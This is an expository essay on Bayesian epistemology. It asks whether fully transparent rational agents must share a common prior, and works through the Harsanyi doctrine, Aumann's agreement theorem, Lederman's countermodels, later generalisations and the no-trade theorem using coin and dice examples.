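# Must fully transparent rational agents share the same prior?

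## What a prior is and what transparency would reveal

In Bayesian theories of rational belief, a prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking some evidence into account. Two agents who study the same evidence can reach different conclusions because they started from different priors. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this can happen to fully rational agents, and they disagree most sharply about agents who are fully transparent to each other. Two such agents, whether people or computer programs, can each see everything the other has observed, what the other believed beforehand, how the other learns, and how the other came to be that way. The question is whether they must then hold the same prior or could still disagree while knowing exactly why.

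### Three tosses and two priors

A coin is either fair, landing heads half the time, or weighted, landing heads three times in four. Ann and Bob are about to watch three tosses of it. A *state* specifies everything that either of them might be unsure about. Here, that means whether the coin is fair or weighted and how each toss lands, so there are 2 × 8 = 16 states. An agent's *prior* assigns a probability to every state. Ann thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or weighted, while Bob thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is weighted. They agree about everything else, including how each kind of coin behaves.

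All three tosses land heads. A weighted coin does that with probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 27/64, and a fair one with probability 1/8, or 8/64. Ann and Bob learn from the tosses by *conditioning* on them. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent sets the probability of every state the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to one. Three heads rule out all but two of the sixteen states.

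| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the weighted coin | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Prior probability of "weighted, three heads" | 1/2 × 27/64 = 27/128 | 1/10 × 27/64 = 27/640 |
| Prior probability of "fair, three heads" | 1/2 × 8/64 = 8/128 | 9/10 × 8/64 = 72/640 |
| Posterior probability of the weighted coin | 27/35, about 0.77 | 27/99, about 0.27 |
| Posterior probability of heads on a fourth toss | about 0.69 | about 0.57 |

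A *posterior* is a probability an agent holds after conditioning on evidence. Ann now thinks the coin is probably weighted and Bob thinks it is probably fair, although they saw the same tosses and neither miscalculated.

The tosses did have the same effect on both of them, in one sense. Ann's odds on the weighted coin went from 1:1 to 27:8, and Bob's from 1:9 to 3:8. Each set of odds grew by a factor of 27/8. Ann's odds were nine times Bob's before the tosses and are nine times Bob's afterwards, and they would stay nine times Bob's however many more tosses the two watched together. (The probabilities can still draw close. After twenty heads in a row both agents would put the weighted coin above 99 percent.)

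Whether a probability is a prior depends on the evidence under discussion. Ann's one half might come from years of handling coins. It would then be a posterior relative to that experience and a prior relative to these three tosses.

An agent's *information partition* represents what the agent is in a position to know. It divides the states into cells, and the agent knows only which cell contains the true state. After the tosses, Ann's partition has eight cells, one for each sequence, and each cell holds two states because she still cannot tell which coin it is. Bob's partition is the same. If he had turned away before the third toss, his partition would have had four cells of four states each. A partition contains no probabilities, so Ann and Bob can have identical partitions and different priors.

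The last basic term is *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a good deal stronger than everyone knowing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, each student in a class has heard that the teacher will be late but thinks nobody else has. As soon as one student says it aloud, the fact is common knowledge. The game theorist Robert Aumann, who gave the idea its standard mathematical form, used an example closer to the coin case, in which two people are present at an event and see each other there, so the event becomes common knowledge between them. According to his *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), their posteriors also become common knowledge if they tell each other what these are and trust each other. Ann's 0.77 and Bob's 0.27 can therefore be common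 knowledge. By Aumann's theorem, two agents with the same prior could not have common knowledge of different posteriors, so this is possible for Ann and Bob only because their priors differ.

### The Harsanyi doctrine and the common prior assumption

The economist John Harsanyi held in the 1960s that rational people assign different probabilities only if their information has differed at some point, a view now called the Harsanyi doctrine. On this view, if Ann and Bob disagree about the coin, either they have had different information or at least one of them is being unreasonable. Bob may, for example, have seen the coin come out of a box with nine fair coins and one weighted one, in which case he should tell Ann.

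The formal counterpart of the doctrine is the common prior assumption. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives each player *i* a prior *pⁱ* over the states, then assumes that *p¹* = *p²* = … = *pⁿ* = *p*. The players can still have different posteriors, since they may have learned different things. Aumann uses the two names interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. The doctrine takes a position on whether rational agents in general have to satisfy the assumption, while a modeller can adopt the assumption to make a problem tractable without having any opinion on that question.

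Economists have adopted the common prior assumption almost everywhere. Aumann listed auctions, insurance, bargaining, securities trading and bankruptcy among the subjects whose theory depends on it, and remarked that a full set of citations would be longer than his paper. Twenty years later, Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, quoted the list and found it still accurate. Oddly, the same economists let people's tastes differ without restriction. Most of this work rests on the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which treats an agent's utilities and probabilities as equally personal. Aumann attributes this difference to ordinary life, where people ask experts how likely something is but not what to like, and criticise friends whose forecasts follow their wishes.

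These economists also have a practical motive for assuming a common prior. If everyone in a model starts from the same prior, any difference in belief must come from a difference in information, which is what they want to study. Without the assumption, their models predict much less. Aumann describes a two-player game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Careful reasoning leads both to a single pair of moves, with the first player winning 1 and the second losing 1. If their priors may differ, another pattern of play is also consistent with each player doing the best they can given their own beliefs. Each expects to win 9 with probability two thirds and lose 9 with probability one third, so each expects to gain 3 from the other. Harsanyi also studied games with differing priors, which he called the "inconsistent case".

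A further justification appeals to experience. Savage often pointed out that enough observations lead people with any "reasonable" priors to similar conclusions, and *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) describes this as the most common defence of assuming that priors differ little. In the coin example, twenty heads would bring Ann and Bob nearly to agreement, but only because they agree about how often each kind of coin lands heads. If they disputed that as well, the same run of heads could move their opinions in opposite directions. Even when observations do bring agents to agreement, that gives no reason to think that they started with the same prior.

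None of these considerations shows that a rational agent has to share anyone's prior. In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) follows the economist Stephen Morris in classing most defences of the assumption as pragmatic. Hédoin finds them unconvincing even on pragmatic grounds, because a theory that permits any tastes is no less ad hoc than one that permits any priors. Hellman reports a more philosophical objection, that there was never a first moment when everyone had the same information, from which their later differences could have grown.

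### Four layers of transparency

Full transparency means that each agent can inspect the other's evidence, prior, updating rule and history of construction, and that both know this. We assume throughout that neither agent can forge or hide a record. Each of these four items provides information that the others don't.

Transparency would reveal each agent's evidence. If Bob had seen a fourth toss that Ann missed, she could find it in his records and condition on it. The agents would then have the same information, which under the Harsanyi doctrine should be enough for them to agree. But Ann and Bob already have the same evidence and still disagree.

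Their priors explain the disagreement, so an inspector would want to see those too. It is less obvious what the inspector would see, because an agent may never have had a prior without evidence. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argued against Aumann that if a model describes only the players' current beliefs about the game and each other, the earlier stage at which they held their priors has no meaning. According to Hédoin, Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. A hypothetical stage is enough here, because to inspect Bob's prior Ann only needs to find out what he would believe if he set aside the evidence from the tosses, whether or not he ever believed it.

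Ann might try to work out Bob's prior from his posterior. Bob's odds are now 3:8, three heads multiply the odds by 27/8, and dividing the first by the second gives 1:9. But this works only if Bob conditions on what he sees. An agent who started at 3:8 and ignored the tosses would announce the same posterior, so Ann also has to see Bob's updating rule. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman constructs cases in which agents share a prior, all update by conditioning, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, yet the posteriors differ because it is not common knowledge that everyone updates by conditioning. In other cases, the posteriors differ because it is not common knowledge which prior the agents share. Full transparency would make both the prior and the updating rule common knowledge.

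The remaining layer is where the prior came from. Bob's one in ten might come from a count of the coins in a box, in which case it was based on evidence and belongs in the first layer. It might instead come from an engineer who typed 0.1 because the field required a number, or from a long process of natural selection or training that had nothing to do with this coin. The usual models take each agent's prior as given, without representing its origin. Hanson (2006) points out in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that agents in these models therefore can't use probabilities to reason about how they got their priors. To allow such reasoning, Hanson had to add a second, larger model around the first.

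Learning the items in this list does not make either agent adopt them. Ann can know that Bob began at one in ten and still begin at one half. In the standard models, she always knows his prior. Aumann argued in 1987 that every player's prior is common knowledge in such a model, because a state that left a prior unspecified would not be a complete description. He added that the priors need not be equal. So in any such model with differing priors, the agents know one another's priors and keep their own.

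By her own rule, Ann should move at least a little on discovering Bob's prior if she thinks he would be less likely to start at one in ten with a weighted coin on the table. His starting point is then evidence about the coin, and she should condition on it. If she thinks the engineer would have typed 0.1 whether or not the coin was weighted, conditioning on it leaves her at 27/35. Aumann drew much the same line in 1976, when he wrote that bringing people's probabilities together makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not where the differences are "innate".

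### Three questions and two senses of "must"

Three questions about transparent agents are easy to confuse: whether their posteriors must agree, whether their priors must agree, and whether any remaining difference would stop them from merging, that is, from handing their resources to one successor that acts for both.

Agents can have the same posterior without having the same prior. If Ann and Bob turn the coin over and find "weighted" stamped on the back by a maker they both trust completely, both posteriors become 1, but their priors are still one half and one in ten. Conversely, an agent who shares Ann's prior but missed the tosses has a posterior of one half, while hers is 27/35. That difference disappears once they share the evidence. Whether agents would merge is a separate question, because it depends on what each would accept from a joint successor, and two parties can accept the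 same arrangement for different reasons.

The word "must" is also ambiguous. It can mean "is required by coherence alone", where coherence is a matter of how an agent's own probabilities fit together. The usual way to show that they don't fit is to find bets that the agent would accept and that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who is 75 percent confident that a claim is true and 30 percent confident that it is false. That agent will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 together and will certainly pay $100. Similar arguments support conditioning as the way to change one's mind over time. Ann and Bob both pass all such tests, so coherence in this ordinary sense does not require them to have the same prior, however closely they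 inspect each other.

Coherence in this sense also allows opposite predictions from the same evidence. After an agent has seen a hundred black ravens and no raven of any other colour, some coherent priors lead it to expect the next raven to be black, and others lead it to expect the next raven not to be. Most people would call the second expectation unreasonable, but that judgment requires a norm of rationality beyond coherence. The other sense of "must" concerns such norms. Subjective Bayesians deny that there are any for priors, while objective Bayesians hold that there are. The best-known candidate is the principle of indifference, which tells an agent to spread its probability evenly over the possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

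Indifference seems to favour Ann, who gave the two coins equal prior probability, but this depends on how one lists the possibilities. Suppose the coin might have any chance of heads between 0 and 1, and an agent spreads its prior evenly over that range, as the two people in Aumann's 1976 illustration do. After three heads, this agent gives the next toss a 4/5 chance of landing heads, whereas Ann gives it 0.69. To single out one prior, a norm must specify which list is right.

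The uniqueness thesis is that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any proposition. In Lederman's Bayesian version, there is one prior, μ, such that an agent with evidence *E* is fully rational about a proposition *P* only if its confidence in *P* equals μ(*P* | *E*). If that is true, transparent and fully rational agents must share a prior, but so must fully rational agents who have never met. Transparency would only reveal who had the wrong prior. Harsanyi thought something like this was compatible with Bayesian principles. Aumann relied heavily on the common prior assumption, but he conceded in 1987 that it is the one element of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach alone. Hédoin concludes that the assumption lies outside Bayesianism strictly understood.

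Hanson's proposal falls between the two senses. It requires an agent's prior to fit the agent's own beliefs about how it came to have that prior. Hanson presents this as a matter of consistency within a single mind, with no appeal to a uniquely correct starting point. But these beliefs are counterfactual, since they are the ones the agent would have held before it had any prior. Someone who thinks coherence applies only to an agent's actual beliefs can accept everything said about Ann and Bob so far and still reject Hanson's condition.

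## Two agents with one prior and different coin tosses

Suppose Ann and Bob have the same prior but see different tosses. Aumann used this example in *Agreeing to Disagree* to illustrate his theorem. Neither agent knows the coin's fixed chance of landing heads, and both have a uniform prior over it from 0 to 1. Ann tosses the coin once in private and gets heads. Bob does the same and gets tails.

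After *h* heads in *n* tosses, an agent with this prior assigns a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to heads on the next toss. Ann, who saw one head, therefore assigns heads a probability of 2/3, and Bob, who saw one tail, assigns it 1/3. When they share these numbers, Ann can infer that Bob saw a tail, since a head would have led him to 2/3. Bob can likewise infer that Ann saw a head. Both now know of one head and one tail, so both revise their probability to (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/2.

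Each agent infers from the other's number what the other saw, rather than averaging the two numbers. If both had tossed heads, both would have said 2/3 and then moved up to 3/4, whereas averaging would have left them at 2/3.

In a harder version, Ann tosses HHHT and Bob tosses HTTT, and neither knows how many tosses the other had. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Ann can no longer work out Bob's tosses from his posterior. A single tail would give him 1/3, as would one head and three tails, or two heads and five tails. Each might be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses, and it is not obvious that they will end up with the same posterior.

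They will, provided they also share a prior about how many tosses each had. Suppose both think each agent had either one toss or four, with equal probability and independently of the other. They announce their posteriors simultaneously, in rounds.

| Round | Ann | Bob | What each can now infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | The other's tosses, except for whether there were one or four |
| 2 | 16/29, about 0.55 | 13/29, about 0.45 | The other had four tosses |
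| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Nothing further |

After the first round, Ann knows that Bob saw either a single tail or one head and three tails. Combined with her own tosses, the first would make her estimate 4/7 and the second 1/2. Given what she has seen, the odds are 21 to 8 in favour of the single tail, so her new estimate is the weighted average, 16/29. If her only toss had been a head, her new estimate would have been 47/98, about 0.48. Bob can therefore infer from her second number that she had four tosses, and she can infer the same about him.

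### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's theorem is that if two agents have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

To prove it, we need a way to handle the endless chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Call an event *public* if both agents know that it has happened whenever it happens. A public event must consist of whole cells of Ann's partition, because if it contained only part of a cell, she would not know in that cell whether it had happened. For the same reason, it must consist of whole cells of Bob's. A fact is common knowledge if a public event has happened that guarantees it. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) uses essentially this definition. The chain follows because both agents know that the public event has happened, and both know that it is public.

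Write *p* for the shared prior, *E* for the event in question, and *a* and *b* for Ann's and Bob's posteriors.

1. The posteriors are common knowledge, so some public event *Z* has happened, and in every state in *Z* Ann's posterior is *a* and Bob's is *b*.
2. *Z* consists of whole cells of Ann's partition. Her posterior is *a* in each of them, so for each cell *C*, *p*(*E* and *C*) = *a* × *p*(*C*).
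3. Her cells do not overlap, so adding up these equations gives *p*(*E* and *Z*) = *a* × *p*(*Z*).
4. *Z* also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, and the same addition gives *p*(*E* and *Z*) = *b* × *p*(*Z*).
5. *p*(*Z*) is greater than zero, so *a* = *b*.

The shared prior matters because steps 3 and 4 use the same *p*. If the priors differ, Ann's addition shows only that *a* is her own prior probability of *E* given *Z*, and Bob's shows only that *b* is his. In the example with the fair and weighted coins, *Z* was "three heads". Ann got 27/35 and Bob got 27/99 by conditioning different priors on that same public event, and no step of the proof requires those numbers to be equal.

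### Four states and four announcements

Each agent can know the other's posterior without the theorem applying. Aumann showed this with four equally likely states. Ann can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The event *E* happens in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1.

Ann's posterior for *E* is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 in her other cell, so Bob knows it. Bob's posterior is 1/3, and Ann knows this because he would have the same information in state 2 as in state 1. They know each other's posteriors, and the two differ. But Bob thinks the state might be 3. In state 3, Ann couldn't rule out state 4, so she wouldn't know whether Bob's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior. The only public event is the full set of four states, and Bob's posterior is not the same in all of them.

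The disagreement disappears if they take turns saying their numbers aloud.

| Announcement | States that nobody has publicly excluded |
|---|---|
| Ann: 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ann: 1/2 | 1, 2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 1, 2 |

Ann says 1/2 twice, but Bob learns only from the second announcement. His announcement of 1/3 rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Ann would then know it and give *E* probability 0. When she repeats 1/2, she rules out state 3.

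Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this procedure always ends in agreement if both partitions are finite. Each announcement may publicly exclude some states, but with finitely many cells the exclusions must eventually stop. From then on, everyone can predict each announcement, so both posteriors are common knowledge and the theorem applies. Before that, the two agents may repeat the same unequal posteriors for many steps before one of them changes. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, described this kind of exchange as the prototype of a rational dialogue.

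### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Two agents can agree on a probability without using most of the information they have between them. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the rolls match. Each person's estimate is 1/6 before rolling and stays 1/6 whatever their own die shows. Both knew this in advance, so it is common knowledge that both estimates are 1/6, and announcing them reveals nothing. If they showed each other the dice, they would know whether the rolls match.

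The same review describes a coin that lands on its favoured side nine times in ten, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. The coin is tossed twice. Each agent sees one of the two tosses, picked at random, and does not know which one the other saw. If both see heads, both are 90 percent confident that the coin favours heads. They already agree, but hearing each other's number moves them both to about 94 percent, because the other may have seen a second head. Their estimates then stop changing, although telling each other which toss they saw would have left them at 90 percent if it was the same one, and moved them to almost 99 percent if it was not.

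Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such gaps are rare, in the sense that with probability 1 a single step of their process takes the agents to the number they would have reached by pooling their information. Fair dice are a special case because all six faces are equally likely. If the faces have slightly different probabilities, from 16.4 to 17.0 percent, an agent's posterior for a match equals the probability of the face the agent rolled, so announcing the posterior reveals the roll. This requires agents who can state and interpret probabilities very precisely.

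*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a more robust condition for agents who make many forecasts. Whenever their combined data would allow a better forecast than a constant guess, at least one agent's own data must also allow some improvement on that guess. If this holds, suitably trained forecasts come close to the best that a chosen class of predictors could achieve with all the data. The fair dice violate this condition because the two rolls together determine the answer, but neither roll alone improves on a constant guess.

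Fully transparent agents can read each other's evidence, so they don't need to infer it from each other's stated probabilities. If they share a prior, both condition it on the same combined evidence and get the same posterior. This result is nearly obvious, but it depends on a few easily overlooked assumptions, which Aumann's proof also makes implicitly.

### Lederman's four hidden assumptions

Lederman found four things that the agents in Aumann's model commonly know, in addition to sharing a prior:

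- which prior they share;
- that each of them updates by conditioning;
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it;
- that nobody conditions on anything false.

Lederman's countermodels drop the common knowledge but keep the underlying facts, and the agents still disagree.

One countermodel has two agents, Evens and Odds, and six states. Evens can tell only which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, and Odds can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Evens gives each state a prior probability of 1/6. Odds does the same if the true state is 1, 2 or 3, but if it is 4, 5 or 6, Odds gives state 5 a prior probability of 4/9 and each of the other five 1/9.

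The two agents assess the probability that the state's number is even. Evens always assigns 1/2, since each pair has one even number. In the lower half, Odds assigns 1/3, because only state 2 is even. In the upper half, Odds gives 1/9 each to states 4 and 6, out of 6/9 for that half, so the posterior is again 1/3. The posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3 in every state, so they are common knowledge. If the true state is 1, the two agents also have the same prior.

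Full transparency would end this disagreement. If everyone can see that Odds has the uniform prior, everyone can exclude states 4, 5 and 6. Evens would then assign probability 1/2 in states 1 and 2, and 0 in state 3. So when Evens announces 1/2, this rules out state 3, and Odds moves to 1/2.

However, Ann and Bob must inspect each other's records openly, each able to see the other reading, like Aumann's two people who see each other at an event. If Ann reads Bob's records in secret, she learns his prior, but it does not become common knowledge. In a related countermodel, Leo and Ulrich have common knowledge that they share a prior but not of which prior it is, and their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/2. Lederman shows that agents can know which prior they share, know that they know, and so on up to any finite number of levels, and still disagree in this way.

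Open inspection also lets each agent check whether the other has updated correctly. In Lederman's example, Diotima and Arnheim share a uniform prior. Diotima has conditioned correctly and is at 1/2, while Arnheim is at 1/3. In one of the three states Arnheim considers possible, Diotima would have reached 1/2 by mistake, when correct conditioning would have put her at 1/4. He therefore learns nothing from her number. If he could see how she reached it, he could rule out that state, and he would move to 1/2 too.

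Whether it also ensures that agents know what they know is less clear. In Lederman's example, a die selects one of six rectangles and Clarisse sees it from a distance. She can't distinguish heights or widths that differ by less than 0.6 centimetres. When she sees a rectangle of 10 by 10, for instance, she can't exclude 10.5 by 10.5, and when she sees 10.5 by 10.5 she can't exclude three of the others. The sets of rectangles she considers possible overlap, so the addition in step 3 of the proof would count some states twice. Whichever rectangle comes up, Clarisse is at 1/2 on whether it is one of four "extreme" ones, while Walter, who sees nothing, is at 2/3. (Lederman then adds two outcomes in which Clarisse gets a clear hint and does know what she knows. They still disagree, at 1/2 and 5/8.)

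The problem would disappear if both agents could read an exact record of which rectangles Clarisse had excluded, because each of the six rectangles leaves her with a different set of possibilities. Someone might object that reading a record involves the same sort of imprecision as looking at a rectangle. Lederman notes that views of this kind can lead to the conclusion that nothing of substance is ever common knowledge. Full transparency would then be impossible.

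Transparency does not ensure that agents condition only on truths. In another countermodel, an agent called Yes is certain that the state is β, and would be just as certain of β if the state were α. A second agent, called Maybe, considers both states possible. Suppose they share a prior that gives each state 1/2, and the true state is β. Neither believes anything false, but Yes gives β probability 1 and Maybe gives it 1/2. Learning that Yes is certain of β gives Maybe no reason to change its probability, because Yes would have been certain of β in either state. Yes can't lower its own probability by conditioning, because conditioning never lowers a probability of 1.

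The same can happen when nobody has forged a record, because the record can still be wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor registers a tail as a head. An agent that conditions on "the coin landed heads" will disagree with one that conditions on "the sensor registered heads", even if they share a prior and can see each other's reasoning. The disagreement goes away if both condition only on the reading, because their shared prior then covers how reliable the sensor is. But this is a rule about what counts as evidence, and transparent agents might not follow it. Lederman points out that subjective Bayesians in Savage's tradition allow a rational agent to be certain of something false. Others hold that evidence must be true, and that an agent that conditions on a falsehood is therefore not fully rational.

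### Weakening the theorem's other premises

Researchers have recently relaxed most of the theorem's other premises, including exact common knowledge. An agent *p*-believes an event if it gives the event a probability of at least *p*. An older result is that if agents with a common prior have common *p*-belief in their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − *p*, which is 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. Pacuit and Yang restate this result and extend it to "plausibility measures", a broad family of ways to represent belief that includes probabilities, as long as plausibilities can be combined by something like addition.

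Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure the shortfall from common knowledge with two numbers, δ and ε. Here δ is how far an event is from being one that both agents can recognise, and ε is how much of that event lies outside the fact in question, both as proportions of the event's probability. If δ and ε are small enough, the posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), which is about three percentage points when both are one percent. The result also covers continuous quantities and noisy communication, but all the agents still share one probability measure.

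In *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, Cepollaro and Di Biagio (2026) don't assume an underlying state of the world, because in quantum physics one may not want to take for granted that a measurement reveals something that was already there. They show that the theorem still holds if the agents share a prior over the possible combinations of measurement outcomes, even if the measurements have no definite order. They expect it might fail only in "Wigner's friend" scenarios, in which one observer is part of what another observer measures.

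*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves an agreement result that doesn't require a prior. A doctor and a computer model exchange forecasts about a new patient each day, then find out what happened. Each must be *calibrated* given the other's previous forecast. For example, across all the days when the model forecasts 0.7 just after the doctor forecasts 0.3, the outcome must average 0.7. The model's forecasts on those days then have a smaller squared error than the doctor's, by an average of 0.4², or 0.16. Every round of disagreement lowers the error, which can't fall below zero, so long disagreements must be rare. On all but a fraction δ of the days, the two come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

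A long record of outcomes replaces the assumption of a common prior here, but Ann and Bob have no such record for their one coin. For single questions like theirs, Collina and colleagues again assume two Bayesians with a shared prior.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, replace the common prior with a family of probability measures for each agent, one for each event the agent might learn. The measure for an event *G* gives *G* probability 1. The measures must also obey a chain rule. If *E* lies inside *F* and *F* inside *G*, the probability of *E* given *G* is the probability of *F* given *G* times the probability of *E* given *F*. This is ordinary conditioning, except that an agent can also have probabilities given an event to which it initially gave probability 0.

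Agents with the same prior can disagree about such events. In one of Yang and Brandenburger's examples, there are four states, *a* to *d*, and two agents share a prior that makes them certain the state is *d*. One learns that it is *b* or *c* and becomes certain that it is *b*. The other learns that it is *a*, *b* or *c* and becomes certain that it is *c*. Each is certain of what the other thinks, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

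The three conditions of Yang and Brandenburger's theorem exclude this. Each agent must be certain of its own probabilities. If an agent would be certain of some smaller event after learning a larger one, the smaller event must also be one it could learn. Finally, the agents must have the same probabilities given the smallest event that contains the true state and that both could learn. This last condition, which they call *local consistency*, replaces the common prior.

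Local consistency permits completely different priors. In another of the paper's examples, one agent starts out certain that the state is *a* or *b*, and the other that it is *c* or *d*. Each considers its two states equally likely, and would consider the other two equally likely if it turned out to be wrong. If the state is *a* and both learn that it is *a* or *b*, both assign probability 1/2 to *a*. They agree because they have the same probabilities given the public event, which is the only consequence of a common prior that the proof of Aumann's theorem uses.

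For fully transparent agents this gains nothing. Once they have pooled their evidence, the smallest event that both could learn is that evidence itself, so local consistency requires them to have the same probabilities given it. Those probabilities are their posteriors, which the theorem was supposed to prove equal. When Ann and Bob had different priors about the weighted coin and both saw three heads, they were not locally consistent, and inspecting each other would not have made them so.

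Stephen Morris, whom Lederman quotes, used Aumann's theorem to argue that since apparently rational people often disagree in public, they can't all have the same prior. Lederman's countermodels show that this doesn't follow for ordinary people, who may not know each other's priors or how the others update. Agents that inspect each other openly and condition only on truths can't disagree for these reasons, so if their posteriors still differ, their priors must differ too. Transparency gives them common knowledge of that difference, but Aumann's theorem assumes a shared prior, so it gives neither of them a reason to change.

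## Two agents who want to bet against each other

Suppose Ann gives a coin a 0.6 chance of landing heads on its next toss and Bob gives it 0.4. They have pooled all their evidence, so only their priors can explain the difference. Ann proposes a bet in which Bob pays her one unit if the coin lands heads and she pays him one unit if it lands tails. She expects to gain 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 units. Bob gives tails a 0.6 chance, so he also expects to gain 0.2 units, even though their winnings will add up to zero whatever happens.

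Ann already knows Bob's prior and how he came by it. If she learns nothing about the coin from this, she stays at 0.6 and still wants to bet, and Bob is in the same position. Both expect to profit, and this is common knowledge between them. That looks suspicious, and the suspicion would be justified if Bob had private evidence, because his eagerness to bet should then worry Ann.

### When an offer to bet is a warning

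Milgrom and Stokey (1982) worked out such a case in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, a paper on trade between people with private information. In their example, two traders (call them Ann and Bob) share a prior over whether some claim is true and over a signal with five possible values.

| Signal | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
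| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann's partition of the signals is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, and Bob's is {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}. The signal is 3. Someone suggests a bet in which Bob pays Ann a dollar if the claim is true and Ann pays Bob a dollar if it is false.

Ann knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, so she thinks the claim is true with probability 2/3. Bob knows only that the signal is 2 or 3, so he thinks the claim is false with probability 2/3. If they reason no further, both accept the bet.

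A slightly more careful Ann asks what she can learn from Bob's acceptance. He assigns probability 2/3 to "false" if the signal is 3, and 5/9 if it is 4. She would expect him to accept either way, so she learns nothing and accepts too. But she wrongly assumes that Bob isn't also asking what he can learn from her acceptance.

Suppose both of them think it through. Bob would refuse at signal 1, where the claim is true four times in five. So if Ann had seen {1, 2}, she would infer from his acceptance that the signal was 2, where the claim is probably false, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob would refuse if he had seen {4, 5}. Ann, who has actually seen {3, 4}, can therefore work out that Bob accepts only if the signal is 3. At signal 3 the claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the bet is worth nothing to her, and she turns it down if she dislikes risk even slightly. The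 economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who would not join any club that would have him.

The general theorem has four assumptions:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before any private information arrived, the traders had already made every trade that would benefit one of them, by that trader's own beliefs, without costing another.
- Their beliefs are *concordant*, meaning that they agree how likely each signal is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false.
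- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as well as not trading.

Under these assumptions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all. The proof uses the same addition over cells as Aumann's theorem. Suppose it were common knowledge that a trade was acceptable to everyone and strictly better for someone. The public event that makes this common knowledge consists of whole cells for each trader. Averaging over those cells shows that each trader would have agreed, before learning anything, to make the trade if that event occurred. So a beneficial trade was still available at the start, which contradicts the second assumption.

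Concordance is weaker than a common prior. The Ann and Bob who watched three tosses had concordant beliefs, because they disagreed only about how likely the coin was to be weighted. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows them to bet before the first toss. Once they have bet as much as they want, seeing three heads gives them no reason to bet again, because it multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor.

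Two risk-averse agents with the same prior and nothing to insure have no reason to make an initial bet on a coin. If one of them later proposes a bet, the other should ask what the proposer has seen. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, however, Ann and Bob can both expect to gain from a bet. Ann has also inspected Bob's evidence and could have predicted his answer from his prior, so she learns nothing about the coin when he accepts.

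### From no bets to a common prior

The no-trade theorem has a converse. In a finite model, if no common prior fits the agents' posteriors, there is a bet that every agent expects to profit from, and it is common knowledge that they all expect this. A bet here is any set of payments that depends on the state and adds up to zero across the agents.

Several people found this independently. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, traces it to his 1991 doctoral thesis and to an argument about games that Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle published in 1990, and credits Yossi Feinberg with rediscovering it. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gave a three-page proof.

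Samet begins by asking which priors could have led Ann to her posteriors. Her posteriors fix the relative probabilities of the states inside each of her cells, but not the probability of the cell itself. So the priors that fit are all the weighted averages of her posteriors, and they form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The priors that fit Bob's posteriors form another convex set. If the two sets share a point, that point is a common prior. If they don't, a flat surface separates them, and the numbers that define it can serve as the payments in a bet. Ann expects to gain from one side of the bet under every prior in her set, and Bob expects to gain from the other side under every prior in his.

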